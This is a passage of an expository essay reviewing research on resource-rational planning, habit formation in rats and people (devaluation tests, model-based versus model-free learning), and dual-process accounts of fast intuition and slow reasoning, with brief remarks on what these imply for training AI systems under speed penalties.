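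The spider experiments partly answer this objection. The optimal model had one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, while the heuristic models had three to nine, and the researchers tested all of them on data held back from the fitting. But the preference for thinking forwards is the kind of extra assumption critics object to. The researchers suggest that people have it because, in daily life, imagining an action's result is usually easier than working out what would produce a given result. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it.

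In a different commentary, Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues object that the formulas need probabilities that people rarely have. Nobody can list the possible outcomes of a marriage or a new job and say how likely each one is. Lieder and Griffiths' fuller definition accounts for some of this uncertainty, because it selects the strategy that does best on average across all the environments consistent with what a person knows. It still requires a way to weight those environments, and the calculations so far mostly concern laboratory tasks whose structure researchers know completely.

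### Who finds the best strategy?

Deciding whether to think about something takes thought, and deciding whether that decision is worth making takes more. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues call this a potential infinite regress and conclude that some part of the decision system has to be inflexible. Correa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with subgoals, since finding the best ones by trying them all takes more computation than solving the original task.

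Lieder and Griffiths reply that people do not usually solve the optimization themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of it. A person only has to run the resulting strategy. This moves most of the computation to the base optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues described for AI training. Rules for when to search can be computed in advance, but the search itself has to be done when the problem comes up. For example, a doctor may have learned over many years which symptoms require careful thought, and still have to work through each difficult case.

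This reply is weakest for unfamiliar problems, where search also matters most. Participants in the spider experiments adapted to a new game within minutes, and the researchers do not know how. Participants may have learned from experience, but they had only 25 rounds, and the first experiment had more than four billion possible states of knowledge. Judging each click by its immediate benefit would be much easier, but this myopic rule generally earned fewer points and predicted people's behaviour poorly.

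Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, offer a partial solution. They consider how people simplify a scene before planning, for example by ignoring the chairs on the far side of a room. According to an earlier theory, people choose the simplification that best balances the quality of the plan against the number of objects to remember. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best simplification requires planning with the full scene, which is what simplifying was meant to avoid.

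In their model, a person planning a path through a maze starts with almost no walls in mind and imagines moving towards the goal. She adds a wall to her mental picture only when the imagined path is about to hit it, and gradually forgets walls she no longer needs. She never has to calculate which walls are worth remembering.

Chen and colleagues tested this on existing data from people planning routes through mazes. In two experiments, participants had to move the mouse over a hidden wall to see it. The new model's predictions of which walls people would look at correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the earlier theory. The two did almost equally well at predicting which walls people remembered, at 0.95 and 0.93. In 40 computer-generated mazes, the new model also gave the best balance of route length, computation and memory for most of the weightings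 tried.

People can therefore save a lot of computation without first solving a harder problem. But the method assumes that the whole maze is in view and that walls matter only when the path comes near them. Someone choosing a career cannot look up each obstacle as she imagines reaching it.

Davis makes a more general criticism in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. Researchers in this tradition often work out what a mind with unlimited computing power would do, then assume that people approximate it as well as their limited resources allow. Davis notes that for many common problems even an approximate answer takes too much computation, and that a heuristic not meant to approximate the ideal sometimes does better with the same resources. He argues that researchers should also study how people represent a problem, since a good representation can make it much easier to solve. His objection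 is strongest against models that start from the ideal answer and weaker against the formula, which allows any strategy the brain can run.

### How well adapted minds are

The method assumes that evolution or learning has brought people close to the best strategy. Gary Marcus and others argue that many mental shortcuts are kluges, clumsy leftovers of evolutionary history. In his commentary on the article, Matteo Colombo questions whether resource rationality can serve as a standard for judging people. He argues that if people have to use heuristics to choose their heuristics, nobody can call a departure from the optimum an error without first saying how large a departure is acceptable.

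Lieder and Griffiths concede much of this. They say it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are" and present the theory mainly as a tool for generating testable models. They also expect it to fail unless selection was strong and long-lasting or the person has had plenty of relevant experience. If many strategies perform almost equally well, evolution need not settle on the best one.

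The last condition matters for the argument from brains. If selection on thinking has been weak, as Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka suspect it has been for energy use, people might plan only because nothing has stopped them, and not because planning is worth the effort. Lieder and Griffiths report some evidence for this possibility. When people judge which way most of a set of dots is moving, they gather more information before answering than would earn them the most points over time.

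But a leftover habit of thinking too much would not explain why people in the spider experiments changed where they looked when the large rewards moved, or why they stopped sooner when one route was clearly ahead. They adjusted their search to what they were likely to gain from it. This doesn't show that people make the best possible use of their minds, but it is enough for the fourth premise, at least in small problems where people get quick feedback on how well they planned.

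## Goal-directed and habitual control in rats and people

The participants in the spider experiments were planning in a new game, but people make many daily choices repeatedly for years. Someone who has worked out the best way to the station can take it every morning without planning the route again. Researchers study this shift from planning to habit by training rats on a single action for days or weeks, then checking whether they still consider its result when they act.

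A habit is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. Someone who moved their kitchen bin last week and still drops a teabag where it used to stand is acting out of habit. Habits and goal-directed actions look the same while the outcome stays good, so an experimenter has to change the outcome to tell them apart.

### The devaluation test

The standard test has three stages. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever and collect a food pellet from a tray. The researchers then make the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat until it is full or by following the pellets with an injection that makes it ill. The lever plays no part in this stage. Finally, the researchers let the rat press the lever again but withhold the pellets, because a rat that received one could learn directly that pressing now has a bad result.

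A rat that presses less in the last stage has combined two facts it learned separately: pressing brings pellets, and pellets are no longer worth having. Researchers call its pressing goal-directed. If the rat presses as often as before, even though it would refuse a pellet, they call the pressing a habit. In the illness version, a control group gets the same pellets and injections but on different days, so illness alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

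In an experiment Adams reported in 1982, rats received a food pellet for every lever press. Once the food had made them ill, moderately trained rats pressed much less, while extensively trained rats showed no clear change. To explain this, Dickinson proposed in 1985 that a rat varies its pace while it is learning and finds that faster pressing brings more food. Later, he suggested, it presses at a steady rate, so it has little recent experience of its pace affecting how much food it gets. Habits also form sooner when rats get food for the first press after a certain time rather than for a certain number of presses, as one would expect if the link between pace and food matters.

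Later experiments show that repetition alone is not enough to form a habit. Rats that can press a lever whenever they like may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Thrailkill and colleagues (2018) rewarded presses only while a 30-second tone was playing, and their rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Those rats earned a pellet in only about half of the tones. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit formed, although the total number of pellets was the same. Predictable rewards therefore seem to matter as well as practice, but when the signal was the lever's appearance, rats formed habits even if only half of the signals led to food.

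### Searching a tree or recalling a value

The best-known explanation of these results comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward which actions to take. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) matched goal-directed and habitual behaviour to two families of algorithm.

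A model-based algorithm learns what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth. It chooses an action by chaining these facts together. For example, pressing a lever delivers a pellet, going to the tray obtains it, and the pellet has a certain value. When several actions are possible at each step, this becomes a tree search.

A model-free algorithm keeps only one number for each action in each situation, a running estimate of the reward that follows. After each attempt it corrects the estimate:

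new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose that α is 0.1, that a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat, and that long training has brought the stored value of pressing to 0.9. Illness then changes the pellet's worth to −1. A model-based rat predicts a bad result and doesn't press the lever. A model-free rat's stored value is still 0.9, because it has not pressed the lever since the illness. During the test each press produces no pellet, so the value falls to 0.81, then to 0.73, and takes 21 presses to drop below 0.1.

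This arithmetic treats pressing the lever and collecting the pellet as a single action. When reward comes only after several actions, a model-free learner uses the stored value of the next situation in place of a result it has not reached yet. Information about the reward then spreads back through the sequence one step at a time.

Damage to different parts of the brain can disrupt one kind of control and spare the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press a lever almost normally but stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. When researchers inactivated a neighbouring region, the infralimbic cortex, in rats that had already formed a habit, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again.

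Those rats could still connect pressing with its outcome, even though they had stopped acting on that knowledge. The role of the infralimbic cortex is less certain. Shipman and colleagues found in 2018 that inactivating it reduced long-practised pressing even when the pressing was goal-directed, so the region may support any well-rehearsed action, habitual or not.

### When to stop deliberating

An animal with both goal-directed and habitual control needs a way to choose between them. Daw and colleagues proposed that each system tracks how uncertain its own estimates are, and that the brain uses the system whose estimates are more certain. In their simulations, the goal-directed system's estimates were more certain early in training, because one new experience immediately improved them for every step of the task. The habitual system's stored values improved more slowly, because new information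 reached the earlier steps only gradually.

The planner remains somewhat uncertain even after practice, because searching a large tree requires shortcuts such as pruning, and Daw and colleagues assumed that every step of search adds some error. Recalling a stored value adds almost none. After enough training, the stored value of pressing the lever therefore became more reliable than the planner's estimate, and the simulated rats stopped responding to devaluation.

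The model also accounts for cases where training does not produce a habit. If a rat can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, it spreads its experience over more actions, and the planner keeps its advantage. Real rats in such tasks remain goal-directed after extensive training. The model predicts that visits to the food tray, which are only one step from the reward, also remain goal-directed. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference in the main experiment was significant only when researchers pooled three groups of rats, two of which had brain lesions.

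In this account, the planner loses control because it has become the less accurate system, and the model includes no penalty for time or effort. Limited computation matters only because it forces the planner to take shortcuts that reduce its accuracy. If Daw and colleagues are right, the shift from planning to habit is little evidence about how a direct penalty on computing time affects a mind.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, focused on time instead. They assumed that planning always finds the true values but takes time. Their rule, a version of the value of computation, compares the expected gain from replacing an uncertain stored value with the true one against the opportunity cost, which is the animal's average reward per second multiplied by the seconds it spends deliberating.

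Suppose a rat at a fork has a reliable stored value of 6 pellets for the left arm and a less reliable one of 4 for the right. After a little practice, the right arm is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8 pellets. If the rat deliberates and finds that the right arm is worth 8, it goes right and gains 2 pellets. If it finds that the right arm is worth 0, it goes left, as it would have without deliberating. Deliberation therefore gains the rat 1 pellet on average. It also takes two seconds, and since the rat has been earning 0.2 pellets a second, it forgoes 0.4 pellets in that time. Further practice narrows the range of values the right arm might have.

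| Practice | Possible values of the right arm | Gain from deliberating | Cost of deliberating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 0 or 8 | 1 | 0.4 | Deliberate |
| Some | 1 or 7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Deliberate |
| A lot | 1.5 or 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Use the stored value |
| Extensive | 3 or 5 | 0 | 0.4 | Use the stored value |

After a lot of practice, the rat does best to stop deliberating. The right arm still has an even chance of being the better one, but the possible improvement is too small to be worth two seconds. If food becomes scarcer and the rat earns only 0.1 pellets a second, it gives up 0.2 pellets by deliberating, and deliberating is worthwhile again.

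Keramati and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the devaluation test. After 40 training trials, the simulated animals were still deliberating and reacted to the devaluation at once. Deliberation time fell to zero after almost 100 trials, and animals with 240 trials of training kept pressing the lever despite the devaluation. As the test went on without food, their average reward fell, so they lost less by delaying and began to deliberate again.

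The rule can miss cases where thinking would help, because it judges the benefit of thinking only from the uncertainty in the stored values. Making a rat ill away from the lever doesn't change those values, so the rule gives the rat no reason to reconsider. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with people who receive new verbal instructions, which improve the planner's knowledge but don't change the stored values. A brain that followed this rule would return to planning only when something disturbed its stored values or lowered its rate of reward.

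The two models make different predictions about an animal that can choose between a very good food and a mediocre one. Keramati and colleagues predict that it will form a habit, since further deliberation is unlikely to reverse its preference. In the model of Daw and colleagues, the difference in value doesn't affect which system controls its behavior. Both models explain why rats keep deliberating between two equally good foods, so experiments with equal rewards can't distinguish the models.

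Other researchers have revised the idea of a single switch between goal-directed and habitual control. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* plans fewer steps ahead as its stored values improve, so planning shrinks gradually with practice. The model in *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning* uses Keramati's rule to decide when to consult working memory, which suggests that the rule could apply to any slow and accurate process. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, most researchers think habits and goal-directed actions compete. The simulations show that an arbitrator between the two would produce the observed behaviour, but not that the brain contains one.

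### Pausing at the fork

Rats running through a T-shaped maze often stop at the junction and turn their heads from one arm to the other before choosing, as we might expect if deliberation takes time. This behavior, called vicarious trial and error, becomes much less frequent after extensive training. Keramati and colleagues interpret the decline as a transfer of control from planning to habit.

Planning is an inference from the pauses and their decline. A rat that looks left and right could be gathering information about the maze or hesitating between two responses of similar strength. The timing fits the devaluation results, since with practice rats stop pausing, as they stop adjusting to a change in the food. But pausing is weaker evidence of search than the devaluation test, in which the rat has to use what it knows about the outcome.

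People's reaction times follow a similar course. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned by trial and error whether to touch the screen when each of two symbols appeared. They took longer to start responding while they were working out the rule than once they knew it. When the experimenters reversed the rule without warning, the delays came back. The time people took to complete the movement stayed the same throughout, which makes it less likely that they were just moving more cautiously.

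People who haven't practised a task also take longer to respond when they have more options, and practice removes the difference. Keramati and colleagues explain this by assuming that deliberation examines each option in turn, whereas using a stored response takes the same time however many options there are. Their model fits only roughly, because it predicts that each extra option adds the same delay, while in real data each one adds less than the one before.

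### Trying to produce habits in people

Extended training has proved much less reliable at producing habits in people than in rats. In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had 31 people press keys to earn two kinds of snack. Some trained for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and returned to the keys. The three-day group adjusted less than the one-day group and kept pressing for that snack. Activity in the posterior putamen, a part of the striatum, also rose with training.

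de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time. In one of them, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, after which the experimenters disconnected one of the electrodes. One group had practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times, and the extra practice did not make the students more likely to go on avoiding a shock that could no longer come. Thirty-three attempts are few compared with what a rat gets, so this experiment alone would prove little.

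The two direct replications of Tricomi's experiment are harder to dismiss. In one, with 64 people, the one-day group pressed about 1,900 times on average during training and the three-day group about 8,600 times. In the other, with 51 people, the averages were about 2,100 and 11,400. In both experiments, both groups pressed less for the unwanted snack, and longer training did not weaken this adjustment. The data from each were almost four times as likely if training length made no difference to the adjustment as if it did. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that two other teams also failed to replicate the original result.

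A difference in instructions may have affected the results. The replications reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they no longer wanted the food, whereas Tricomi and colleagues told them this only on the first day. A daily reminder could keep people thinking about the outcome. In the second replication, some people in the longer-trained group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, although their overall scores for automatic behaviour were not significantly higher. Pressing may have become easier to start without becoming a habit in the strict sense.

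### Habits under time pressure

In 2019 Hardwick and colleagues reported that people return to practised responses when they have to hurry. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes the experiment, in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped once they had learned the pairs, after about 40 trials. Both groups then had to learn a new arrangement in which two of the symbols had swapped keys. When people had to respond very quickly, the group with long practice pressed the old keys more often than the other group. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the two groups pressed the old keys equally rarely.

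Hardwick and colleagues concluded that habits can be ready for use even while people act on their goals, and that slower, goal-directed control normally corrects them in time. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) reviews further studies that found traces of this correction. After a change, people with long practice took longer to respond, even when they answered correctly.

However, learning a new key is different from losing interest in a reward, and *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared the two directly. When people had only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they made more habitual responses in the key-swapping task than in a devaluation task. Extra time reduced habitual responding in the key-swapping task but increased it in the devaluation task. The hurried errors may therefore show that a practised movement becomes available faster than a new one, not that people stop taking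 outcomes into account. In the second replication by de Wit and colleagues, people also had to react to pictures that stayed on screen for only 0.8 seconds. In each group, they pressed about 22 times out of 27 opportunities for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times out of 27 for the other.

Researchers have since tried other ways to produce habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after a single session of about an hour. The method required excluding about half of the participants in one version and 30% in another, and nobody had yet checked whether it measures the same thing as other habit tests. Another study used a novel free-operant framework to train people through a phone game instead of in the laboratory. Longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation, as it does in rats, but the most engaged players tended to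 stay goal-directed even though they received more training and more rewards. Repetition may be less likely to produce a habit when a person is still paying attention.

*The evaluation of devaluation* shows that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. A person who has eaten plenty of chocolate but would still enjoy another piece has a reason to keep pressing for it. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of control at once to avoid inferring one from a failure of the other. Their 60 participants learned habitual sequences of actions while also pursuing goals that sometimes matched the sequence and sometimes conflicted with it.

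The rat experiments give good evidence that repetition can replace search with stored responses, as long as the reward is predictable and the choice is simple. In people, there is strong evidence that practice makes responses faster and more automatic, but little reliable evidence that a few days of practice make them ignore what their actions achieve.

### What brings deliberation back

Researchers have used "two-step" tasks to study whether people plan more when more is at stake. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* describes a version in which each round offers one of two pairs of rockets. In each pair, one rocket always flies to place C and the other to place D. The points available at C and D range from 1 to 9 and drift slowly over the game.

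Suppose a player takes a rocket from the first pair to C and finds that C now gives 9 points. If the next round offers the second pair, a planner knows which of those rockets also goes to C and takes it. A player who relies on model-free learning has raised only the value of the rocket she used, so her discovery doesn't help her. Researchers can therefore estimate how much people plan by measuring how readily they carry a discovery over from one pair to the other.

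Planning does not always earn more in tasks of this kind, and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* questions the common assumption that such tasks capture a trade-off between accuracy and mental effort. In 2017, Kool and colleagues used this point to test the effect of stakes by multiplying the rewards in two versions of the task, only one of which let people make better choices by planning. People planned more for larger rewards only in that version. If high stakes simply made people try harder, they should have planned more in both.

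These results depend on the task measuring planning accurately, and it sometimes does not. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed through simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning under certain conditions. In an exploratory analysis of the phone-game study, people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed in the devaluation test, not more habitual, and model-based learning was not linked to either kind of behaviour. The two tests may measure different abilities, so the finding about stakes may not apply to the habits that rats form.

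Evidence that novelty restores goal-directed control comes mostly from rats. Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats to press a lever for food until pressing became a habit in one box, then tested them in a box with a different look, smell and feel. In the new box the rats pressed less for food that had made them ill, which showed that the habit had not transferred. The researchers had paired the food with illness in both boxes, so the rats could not treat it as safe in the new one.

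Surprise can also make habitual lever pressing goal-directed again, even in a familiar box. Bouton and colleagues (2020) gave some rats a session in which their usual pellets were switched from grain to sugar, or the reverse, and pressing that would otherwise have been habitual became sensitive to devaluation. In another experiment, an unexpected meal of a different food in the home cage just before the test had the same effect. The researchers suggest that surprise may renew a rat's attention to what it is doing, or may work like a change of place.

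These findings contradict a recent theory that habit learning erases the knowledge that an action produces a particular outcome. Together with the infralimbic cortex experiments, they are strong evidence that trained rats keep this knowledge. The evidence that novelty is the trigger is somewhat weaker, since much of it comes from one laboratory and from rats earning food in small boxes.

The distinction between using search less and losing it is important for speed pressure. In the toy model, a habit reduces how much an animal gains from the x bits of search in a familiar situation, but the search machinery that f covers stays in place. The rat can use it again when a stored answer becomes unreliable, and nothing in these experiments puts pressure on the rat to get rid of it. Training an AI system under a speed penalty could alter the machinery itself, because gradient descent can change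 the parameters that search depends on. If the training situations are as repetitive as those in a rat's lever box, the system may lose search altogether and be unable to return to it in a new situation.

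## Fast intuition and slow reasoning

With enough practice, a rat stops checking whether pressing a lever still gets it anything it wants. People also answer many questions quickly, including some that seem to need careful reasoning. Psychologists often explain this by dividing thought into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, reflective kind. When experimenters make people answer almost at once, some of them are right before they have had time to reflect. This counts against the popular version of the division, in which intuition suggests an answer and reflection corrects it if the person takes the trouble. If that version were accurate, speed pressure would leave a mind with its uncorrected intuitions.

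### What separates the two kinds

*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines a Type 1 process as one that starts automatically when its trigger appears and needs little working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Recognizing a friend's face is an example. A Type 2 process relies on working memory and lets a person reason about a supposition without confusing it with what she believes, as when she works out how she would get home if the trains stopped.

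Type 1 processes tend to be fast and unconscious, and Type 2 processes slow and conscious, but Evans and Stanovich don't define the types by these traits. They call it a fallacy to assume that a fast answer came from a Type 1 process, or that Type 1 processes cause every mistake. They also gave up the labels System 1 and System 2, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, because the labels suggest two single systems in the brain. Type 1 covers a mixture of processes, including emotional reactions, inborn abilities and rules practised until they become automatic. Kahneman himself called the two systems "fictitious characters", as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out.

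Some of the evidence for two types of thinking comes from conflicts between logic and belief. In experiments from 1983, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. Given "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive", 71% accepted the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is true but does not follow. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form when it concluded that some millionaires are not rich. Belief also affected judgments of valid arguments. People accepted 89% of those with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones.

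When later experimenters hurried people or gave them something to remember while they reasoned, belief influenced the answers more and logic less. Evans and Stanovich argue that if hurrying had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and both influences would have weakened. But Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite one experiment in which less time did not increase the effect of belief, and another in which more time may have increased it. Thompson et al. (2018) describe people who gave answers consistent with logic and probability even under a very tight deadline.

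Critics have attacked the division between the two kinds of thinking. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, argues that their model is close to the single-process theory they reject. Science Trends' *Reasoning comes in degrees not different kinds* describes work that places styles of reasoning on a continuum. Wim De Neys, who has run many of the experiments on fast answers, argued in 2021 that no experiment could settle whether there are one or two kinds, and that little depends on it. *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* (2021) replies that he is right only if the debate is about defining properties, and that the debate makes sense if it is about how the mind processes information.

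The argument from brains does not depend on this question, because neither type of thinking is the same as goal-directed search. Type 2 thinking makes search possible by letting a person imagine an action before taking it, but it can also be the slow application of a rule. A child doing long division, for example, relies heavily on working memory but follows a fixed procedure and compares no outcomes.

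### Why a mind might keep two speeds

Resource rationality suggests why a mind might have a fast way of thinking and a slow one. Lieder and Griffiths's formula defines the best strategy in the set H that a brain can run, but not how many strategies H should contain. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths studied this question in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), using simulations of a single choice between two options and of planning under uncertainty. A mind with more strategies can match its thinking more closely to each problem, but needs more time and effort to choose a strategy.

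Suppose a person meets three kinds of problem equally often and has three strategies. The table gives invented values for how well each strategy does, after subtracting a penalty for thinking time.

| Strategy | Familiar problem | Moderate problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| React at once | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Think briefly | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Think for a long time | 4 | 6 | 9 |

If she can have only one strategy, thinking for a long time is best, with an average of 6.3. If she can react at once or think for a long time, and always picks the better of the two, she averages 8.3. With all three she averages 9. If each strategy after the first adds 1 unit of effort to every decision, because she has to work out which one to use, two strategies leave her with 7.3 and three with 7, so two are best. If each extra strategy adds only half a unit, three are slightly better. If every problem were familiar,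 she would do best by always reacting at once.

Milli and colleagues' simulations gave similar results. The best number of strategies depended on how varied the environment was and how much effort it took to choose between strategies. When two were best, one was fast and made more errors, and the other was slow and accurate. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) add that under a plausible range of conditions the fast strategy should not deliberate at all.

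Limited time can therefore be a reason to keep a slow strategy alongside a fast one if problems vary. But the theory, like the rest of resource rationality, barely addresses f, which is what it takes to build a slow strategy.

### The bat and the ball

The best-known test of intuition against reasoning is a small sum. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people answer 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b, the bat costs b + 1.00, so

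2b + 1.00 = 1.10

and b is 5 cents. The wrong answer comes from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, which would be correct if the bat simply cost $1.00.

The usual explanation is that everyone thinks of 10 cents first and a few people correct themselves. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) tested this kind of explanation on other reasoning problems with a two-response method, in which participants answer immediately and then get extra time before giving a final answer. In some experiments, they had to give the first answer under a tight deadline or while holding something else in memory, which left little capacity for deliberate reasoning. If correct answers came only from deliberation, they should be rare in the first response and appear in the second.

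People often gave the correct answer in their first response, and they did so quickly and with high confidence, which would be surprising if they were guessing. *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) then reported seven studies on the bat-and-ball problem itself. Correct final answers were infrequent, but more than half came from people whose first response was already correct.

*The smart intuitor*, by Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, measured how strongly cognitive capacity correlates with answering reasoning problems correctly the first time and with correcting a wrong first answer. The correlations were 0.44 and 0.22. Squaring them shows that capacity can account for about 19% of the variation in the first and 5% in the second. People who do well on such problems seem to succeed more through good intuitions than through careful checking.

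These results count against the popular version of the two-process theory, but they do not show that people reached the right answer without reasoning. A deadline and a memory task reduce deliberation without ruling it out, and a person who is good at arithmetic might solve 2b = 0.10 in the time available. Some critics doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. They also point out that people often know how they reached 10 cents, so the wrong answer is not a clear case of unconscious thought either. A correlation with cognitive capacity does not settle the matter, because people with greater capacity may have practised more mathematics and learned to give quick answers that once took them effort.

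### What starts deliberation

If intuition can produce the correct answer, deliberation needs a different explanation. The popular version, in which only slow reasoning can produce the correct answer, also has a logical gap. A conflict between the fast answer and the correct one cannot trigger slow reasoning, because the mind cannot notice the conflict until slow reasoning has begun.

De Neys closes the gap by assuming that a problem can prompt several intuitions of different strengths. His account, set out in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, is that people deliberate when competing intuitions are close enough in strength to leave them uncertain. A simple way to put a number on the uncertainty is

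U = 1 − |strength of one intuition − strength of the other|

with strengths between 0 and 1. Suppose a person deliberates whenever U is above 0.5. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2, U is 0.3, so she answers 10 cents without a second thought. If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, U is 0.9, and she stops to think. If practice has changed them to 0.3 and 0.9, U is 0.4, and she is right immediately. Deliberation ends when it has strengthened one answer enough to bring U back below the threshold.

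Several findings fit this account. *Second-guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) reviews evidence that people who give the intuitive wrong answer can often sense that it is questionable. For *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity while people judged, for example, whether someone with a stereotypical engineer's hobbies was an engineer or one of the far more numerous nurses. They report that the brain is sensitive early on to conflict between the stereotype and the numbers. According to The Psychologist, people in the 2017 study who were less confident in their first answer tended to spend longer on it afterwards and were more likely to change it.

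Uncertainty alone does not determine when people should deliberate. Someone torn between two sandwiches may have a U close to 1 and still have no reason to spend ten minutes choosing, while someone fairly sure about which house to buy has a reason to check. The value of a computation also depends on the stakes, so a sensible threshold for deliberating would change with them. Commentators on De Neys's article similarly objected that several mechanisms probably start and sustain deliberation, and that people can also deliberate without a conflict to prompt them. For example, a person can decide to take her time over an exam question before she sees it.

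Another difficulty is that people can be confident and wrong. Evans and Stanovich cite evidence that people rarely reconsider an answer that feels right, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. In De Neys's account, someone with a strong wrong intuition and no competing one gets no signal to stop and think. That may well be how people behave, but it makes uncertainty a poor cue for thinking in the unfamiliar situations where thinking would help most.

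The account is also hard to test while it is stated only in words. Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), a group that includes De Neys, criticize theories of this kind for being mostly verbal and not specifying when deliberation starts. They have built six computational models that make different assumptions about when it starts. Their results are preliminary, so the account is a plausible explanation of why people pause, but nobody has yet shown that it is better than rival explanations.

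### How practice makes reasoning fast

In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed an explanation of automatization, which is how a slow, effortful task becomes quick and easy. A beginner works out the answer step by step, and each time she does, she remembers the problem and its answer. When she meets the problem again, she starts working it out and searching her memory at the same time, and she uses whichever answer comes first.

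Each repetition adds another stored answer that might arrive early. Suppose that a single memory takes between 1 and 9 seconds to come back, with every time in that range equally likely. The fastest of n memories then arrives after

1 + 8/(n + 1)

seconds on average. That is 5 seconds with one memory, 3 seconds with three and 1.25 seconds with 31. If working out the answer takes 4 seconds, calculation beats a single memory on average but loses to three. The formula also reproduces a familiar feature of practice, which is that early repetitions speed people up much more than later ones.

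Logan and Stuart Klapp studied this in 1991 with sums such as "A + 2 = C", which beginners check by counting through the alphabet. At first people took longer when the number was larger, because they had more letters to count. After long practice, the size of the number hardly mattered. When the sums used letters that people had not practised, they went back to counting. People had memorised the answers to the practised sums and had not become faster at counting.

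Practice can also make a rule automatic, which would help people with problems they have never seen. The bat-and-ball studies suggest that this happens, though not often without help. *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) tested whether repetition alone would teach people the answer by giving them 100 items. When people learned, the learning was robust, and it was as likely to begin with a sudden intuition as with deliberation. But Raoelison (2019) reports that few people learned. Feedback did not significantly improve their performance, although negative feedback made them slower.

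A short explanation worked much better. De Neys and his colleagues explained the solution to people and then tested them with the two-response method. Most people now solved the problems correctly in their first answer, and the improvement lasted at least two months. The explanation was too brief for them to have memorized a list of answers. After only a little reasoning, they had apparently learned a way of reading the problem that they could use under time pressure.

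### What a fast correct answer shows

A fast correct answer may come from a memory of that exact problem, from a shallow rule that happens to work, or from an understanding that practice has made quick to use. All three look the same on problems a person has practised, but they give different results on new ones.

| Problem | Correct answer | Remembering "5 cents" | Subtracting, then halving |
|---|---|---|---|
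| Total $1.10, bat costs $1.00 more than the ball | 5 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Total $2.60, bat costs $2.00 more than the ball | 30 cents | 5 cents | 30 cents |
| Total $1.10, bat costs $1.00 | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| One bat and two balls cost $1.60, bat costs $1.00 more than one ball | 20 cents | 5 cents | 30 cents |

Raoelison's few learners handled different amounts and told the real problem apart from versions like the one in the third row, which they could not have done by remembering one answer or by always halving. But they could have been halving only when they saw the words "more than", a shortcut that fails only in the last row. The experiments therefore show that fast answers can depend on the structure of a problem, but not how deep the understanding goes. Evans and Stanovich make the related point that practised cues serve people well in a "benign" environment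 but badly in one where other people arrange the cues to exploit them.

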